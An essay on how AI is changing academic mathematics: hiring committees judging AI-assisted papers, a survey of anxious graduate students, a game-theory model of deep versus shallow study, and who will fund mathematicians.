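In early August, Daniel Litt described where this could lead in a talk called "The End of Mathematics", given to mathematicians at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said there was a chance of a world with no high-quality mathematics research, in which human expertise in the subject is "totally lost". He presented this as a worst case rather than a forecast. It could happen even if Bubeck is right that people have to do the understanding themselves, because they could stop doing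 it.

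## Will people go on doing mathematics, and will anyone pay them to?

People did mathematics long before universities paid them to do research, and they could go on doing it if the paid jobs disappeared. Pierre de Fermat, whose Last Theorem occupied mathematicians for more than three centuries, earned his living in the law. Amateurs can continue for as long as they enjoy it, but professionals also need an employer who thinks their work is worth a salary.

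### What happened to chess

Richard Borcherds, a British Fields medallist, says AI is already better than him at almost everything he does, according to Mint. He compares mathematics to chess, which people still play, study and enjoy even though computers overtook them long ago.

Chess has become more popular since IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess.com, the largest site for playing online, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022. Not every account belongs to an active player, and many people joined because of the pandemic or a television series about a chess prodigy, but strong computers clearly didn't put people off the game. Tristan Buckmaster thinks they improved it. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026), he says that chess programs gave far more people access to high-level preparation, which produced the most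 globally diverse generation of top players ever.

The growth in the number of chess players has not made the world title more lucrative. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played their 1990 title match for $3 million, while Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024, a drop of about two-thirds after inflation. One match doesn't show what players earn overall, though, and some now make money from streaming and online lessons, which nobody could do in 1990.

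The comparison with chess works less well for research. Chess players compete against other people under rules that ban help from computers, so a win still counts even if a phone could have beaten both players. Mathematicians have won rewards for new results, and a theorem that a machine has already proved isn't new. Buckmaster adds that mathematics is "not performative" and doubts that anyone would watch two Fields medallists "duke it out on a livestream".

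Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, writes in *Math after AI* that sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels. The duels tested people in person, but they also led mathematicians to keep their methods secret, including the solution of the cubic equation.

Chess also gives reason to doubt that people and AI will remain partners. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, describe "centaur" tournaments, in which each team combined a person with a computer. Teams soon tended to lose whenever the person overruled the computer's first choice, and the tournaments became rare. Kontorovich doesn't think mathematics has reached that point or will in the foreseeable future.

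Nestor Guillen compares mathematics with dancing and poetry in his September essay, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026). People can enjoy all of these without an opponent, and a poem is still worth writing even if somebody else has written a better one. Ravi Singh, who reported Borcherds's remark in Mint, recalls a schoolteacher asking him to make four equilateral triangles from six matchsticks. He was sure it was impossible until he realised the next day that he could build a pyramid. He says it didn't matter whether he was the first or the last to solve it.

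Not every researcher feels this way. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) contains anonymous comments from graduate students and postdocs. One was relaxed about AI because making discoveries personally had never been their main aim: "I just wanted to know". Another disliked the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might leave if the job came to that. Most people who dance or write poems aren't paid for it, so Guillen's comparisons are more reassuring about whether people will go on doing mathematics than about whether anyone will pay them to.

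### How mathematicians win jobs

A new PhD who wants a research job usually sends a list of papers, a plan for future work and letters from established mathematicians. Later in a career, grants count too. Most members of a hiring committee work in other areas and can't judge the papers closely, so they rely on the letters and on the journals that accepted the papers. According to Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, committees assume that a journal's prestige indicates a good paper and that good papers indicate a good mathematician.

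The second assumption fails when AI can supply the proof. Baker sits on several editorial boards, where he sees a consensus emerging that journals should judge the mathematics itself and not how much of it came from AI. He agrees, but points out that this leaves hiring, tenure and prize committees to work out what the author contributed.

Recommendation letters can help, because a supervisor who has argued with a student for five years knows what the student understands. But the supervisor also wants the student to get a job, and committees struggle to compare letters from different writers. The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving status, pay and promotions to people who fill important gaps in understanding, even if AI has already proved the theorems. He withdrew the idea within hours, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), because mathematicians have few agreed ways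 to judge anything except proofs.

Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, model what applicants and hiring committees may do in this situation. Each applicant chooses between deep study and shallow study with AI, which takes less effort and produces many papers but no understanding. The committee sees only whether the applicant has many papers and whether they pass an interview. Applicants who understand their field always pass the interview, while the others fail with probability τ.

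Let W be the value of the job and δ the extra cost of deep study. The strongest applicants publish a lot whichever way they study. If the committee hires people who have many papers and pass the interview, deep study is worth W − δ to a strong applicant, and shallow study is worth (1 − τ)W on average. Deep study is therefore better when τW > δ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the job is worth 100 points to an applicant and the effort of deep study takes away 30. If the interview catches half of the people who don't understand their field, deep study is worth 70 and shallow study 50. If it catches only one in five, shallow study is worth 80, and even the strongest applicants do better by letting AI write their papers.

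If applicants of medium ability study deeply, they write few papers, so this committee would reject them even though they pass the interview. They have a reason to study deeply only if the committee hires people with few papers and the interview is accurate enough to make the effort worthwhile.

The model also has two bad outcomes that no one can change by acting alone. If a committee values papers enough to hire people for them regardless of understanding, everyone who can produce papers with AI does so, and nobody studies deeply. If the committee values papers less than that, applicants may still all choose shallow study. The committee then learns that the people who pass its interview were just lucky, and it hires nobody. An applicant who studied deeply would gain nothing, because the committee couldn't tell that person from the lucky ones.

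Real students can use AI and learn from it at the same time, which the model doesn't allow. The model shows that a department can influence how students study by changing how much weight it gives to papers and how well it interviews applicants, though the result isn't evidence of how applicants behave.

### A class that started before ChatGPT

Students who began American PhDs in autumn 2022 chose their career before ChatGPT, which came out during their first term. Collas (2026) says in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, dated August, that language models still behaved in mathematics like badly educated students a year earlier, when these students had finished their third year. An American PhD often takes five years, so many of them are now applying for postdoctoral jobs.

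The survey by Brandenberger and her colleagues, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doesn't identify who belongs to this class. But its 268 respondents, about 85% of them graduate students, describe what AI changes at each stage.

AI can take away a student's first project. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed somebody to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could do these now, but the respondent learned a lot from them and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent wants supervisors to keep giving students such projects even when ChatGPT could do the work.

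AI also changes how students read and think. One student can now clear up most questions about a paper without waiting to meet a supervisor. Another sometimes asks AI to explain an argument step by step, and then finds it harder to work through the next one alone. A third gets stuck less often because AI always has suggestions, but finds it hard to look for other ideas once it has offered several, and has missed obvious ones that it didn't suggest.

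Choosing a thesis problem has become riskier. A well-known conjecture used to be attractive because people would care about the answer, but one respondent gave up at least two projects for fear of spending months on a problem only for AI to solve it. Another said partial results are no longer publishable, since somebody may soon publish a full solution. Newly invented problems are also at risk. One research group presented unfinished work to a visiting student, who then privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

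Students who avoid AI may fall behind in publications. One student avoided it to develop as a mathematician and saw that many students who used it had more papers. Another had an adviser who expected students to use it heavily. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) had warned that institutions might reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would disrupt hiring and funding. Using AI also costs money. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for subscriptions, 62% paid out of their own pocket and 23% had help from a department or university.

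Finally, the student applies for jobs. OpenAI's October release came in the middle of the application season, and Tristan Humbert had to redraft his research plan. Applicants also have to convince committees that their papers reflect their own ability. One respondent asked how committees would "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers", and noted that senior professors had proved themselves before AI arrived. The class of 2022 has a small advantage over later classes because its members may have papers from 2024, which are still good evidence of ability.

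Nearly 70% of respondents said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. The survey closed on 8 October, and almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's release. It spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to reply. Many who say they are less likely to stay will stay anyway, so the result is a sign of low morale but can't be used to predict how many will leave.

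### Testing people instead of papers

According to Bumiller, Terence Tao and other mathematicians want stronger oral defences, more human-centred training, and more use of AI for creativity and finding new patterns. In Pal and Park's model, a better oral examination raises τ, because fewer people can pass it without understanding their work. They report similar proposals from other groups. A summit on the future of the PhD recommended giving less weight to a dissertation's text and more to its defence and other in-person assessments. A working group in theoretical computer science proposed that committees review at most three works per applicant and ask for a blackboard talk.

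Max Weinreich thinks mathematicians gain understanding by writing papers themselves, and that neither close reading nor drawing on chalkboards can replace this. His essay, *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), makes a good case for letting students do their own research. But his argument is compatible with examining students on their research afterwards, which would give them a reason to do the work themselves.

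Better examinations would help departments choose between candidates but would not create jobs. One survey respondent suspected that tenured professors dominate discussion of a future in which mathematicians spend their time explaining AI's proofs, and found it hard to imagine anyone funding such work on a large scale.

Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, warned that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month, The Indian Express reports. A paper in a leading journal helps an applicant because few people can write one. If anyone with $100 could, such a paper would be little evidence of its author's ability. Journals, which depend largely on unpaid referees, would also receive far more papers than they could handle.

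*Hostages* (2026) argues that a career built on peer-reviewed articles no longer seems feasible, and that people can't referee AI-written papers without using AI themselves. According to Pal and Park, arXiv, the free site where mathematicians post papers before publication, now limits each person to two submissions a month.

One young researcher in the survey would be relieved to see the end of "publish or perish", and expects good teaching and exposition to count for more. But a student applying this winter can't wait for departments to announce what they will reward. The safest course for now is to have both a long list of papers and a deep understanding of them, which takes more work than either alone.

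### Who would pay?

Baker says that most universities employ so many mathematicians primarily because lots of undergraduates take mathematics classes. Collas complains that mathematicians are "funded as if theorems were the product" and offer teaching as the justification. If they are right, AI could take over proving theorems without removing the teaching that funds most salaries. Universities would have more reason to cut jobs if fewer students took mathematics, or if AI taught them.

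Barak expects teaching to remain important because he thinks people who want to control their own future will need an educated society even more as AI becomes more powerful. He also points out that mathematicians have lived on many kinds of income, from royal patronage to day jobs, and that this can change again. Through those changes, a community of people who value one another's work has lasted since Archimedes.

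He also defends research driven by curiosity. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, which people now use in cryptography. Barak says such uses take so long to appear, and are so hard to predict, that we couldn't soon find out whether communities of AI systems would serve us as well as human ones. He concludes that it would be unwise to replace people.

These are good reasons for a society to pay mathematicians, but universities may not act on them. They could keep teaching mathematics but hire teachers who get no time for research. Baker replies that the best teachers will be those who devote their lives to studying the subject. That argument is more convincing for advanced courses than for first-year calculus, which enrolls many of the students.

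Weinreich's plan is more radical. According to *Math after AI*, he wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. Barak sees no future for an AI-free academic subject, because anyone who cares about applications has to use what AI discovers. He also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that used AI. This has been a practical question since November, because a number theorist who refused to cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to keep treating the hypothesis as an assumption.

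Barak is right about the subject as a whole, but a department could still keep a few AI-free posts. Weinreich thinks the best mathematicians will have to avoid AI to go on showing their value to one another. But a department would struggle to enforce a ban on AI. One student in the survey doubted that people tell the truth about how much AI they use, so the department would need to examine candidates for these posts in person too.

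Kontorovich believes human experts would find work even if AI could solve every problem without help and teach better than any person. He argues that most people want to learn from other people, and cites the unpopularity of online lessons during the Covid pandemic and the failure of massive online courses. Koberda is less confident. He can imagine an AI that is better company than any human teacher, and fears that a break in the training of mathematicians could be impossible to repair. He mentions that the University of Chicago considered replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, though it apparently didn't go ahead.

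The pandemic is weak evidence for Kontorovich's claim, since a video call with a whole class is very different from a tutor that answers one student's questions. But he doesn't need every university to agree with him, because he expects those that keep investing in mathematics to do better than those that cut it, and others to notice. Koberda replies that this could take decades, long enough for the culture to be lost.

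Some new money for mathematicians is coming from work on AI. According to The Indian Express, eight Chinese institutions launched an alliance for mathematics and AI at Tsinghua University on 11 October, with the aim of building a network of more than 1,000 scientists. Collas reports that AI companies commission mathematicians to write new training material, and that firms such as Math, Inc. hire everyone from doctoral students to senior researchers. Mathematicians' skills are in demand now, but many of these jobs involve building systems that may later need fewer mathematicians.

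Grants are harder to predict. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a postdoc at $40,000 a year. AI may well be the better buy if the grant is meant to prove theorems, but not if it is meant to train someone who understands the subject. Hugo Duminil-Copin told the Guardian, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, that society will have to choose how much it values human identity. Society will make that choice partly through its decisions about grants.

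A column in Daily Maverick predicts, without giving figures, that PhD programmes will be decimated, that students will flee to other subjects and that some mathematics departments may disappear. Students who enrolled in autumn 2026 had decided before the October release. American doctoral programmes take most applications around the turn of the year, and applicants usually have until mid-April to accept an offer. So the first admissions figures to reflect both the October release and the Riemann proof will come in spring 2027, when departments will also know how many of the class of 2022 they have hired.
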